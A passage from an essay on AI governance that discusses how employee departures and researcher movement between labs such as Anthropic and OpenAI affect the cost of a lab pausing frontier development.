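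Employees can also pressure their employers by leaving. Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July as an Anthropic employee and resigned in September with a public warning. Jon Benton had left Anthropic shortly before, complaining that AI companies invested too little in safety, according to Business Standard. Amodei published his essay within days of Coxon's exit. The timing suggests some influence, but Amodei gave other reasons and had already signed the letter. But a lab that loses its most worried employees has fewer people left to argue for restraint.

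Movement between labs harms restraint if researchers who want to work on the most capable models leave a lab that pauses. The paused lab then loses people as well as time, so pausing sets it back further if its rivals carry on. Non-compete clauses can't stop researchers from joining those rivals in California, and the labs couldn't lawfully agree not to hire them. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe made similar agreements about their engineers in the 2000s and paid $415 million in 2015 to settle the resulting lawsuit.

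A pause would probably set a lab back more through lost time than through lost staff. On the earlier estimates, losing a tenth of its researchers would delay a lab by weeks, while a six-month pause would delay it by six months. Departures would cause a longer delay if a few exceptional people left, or if the lab's share price fell and many employees left for better pay.

There is little evidence on whether researchers would leave during a pause, because no leading lab has paused for long. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for about two weeks in the summer of 2026, and there were no public reports of researchers leaving because of it. A joint pause lasting a year would be a much harder test. If all the leading labs took part, impatient researchers would have to wait or join a firm outside the agreement. Most new labs could offer them freedom but not frontier-scale compute,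 unless a supplier or investor provided it.
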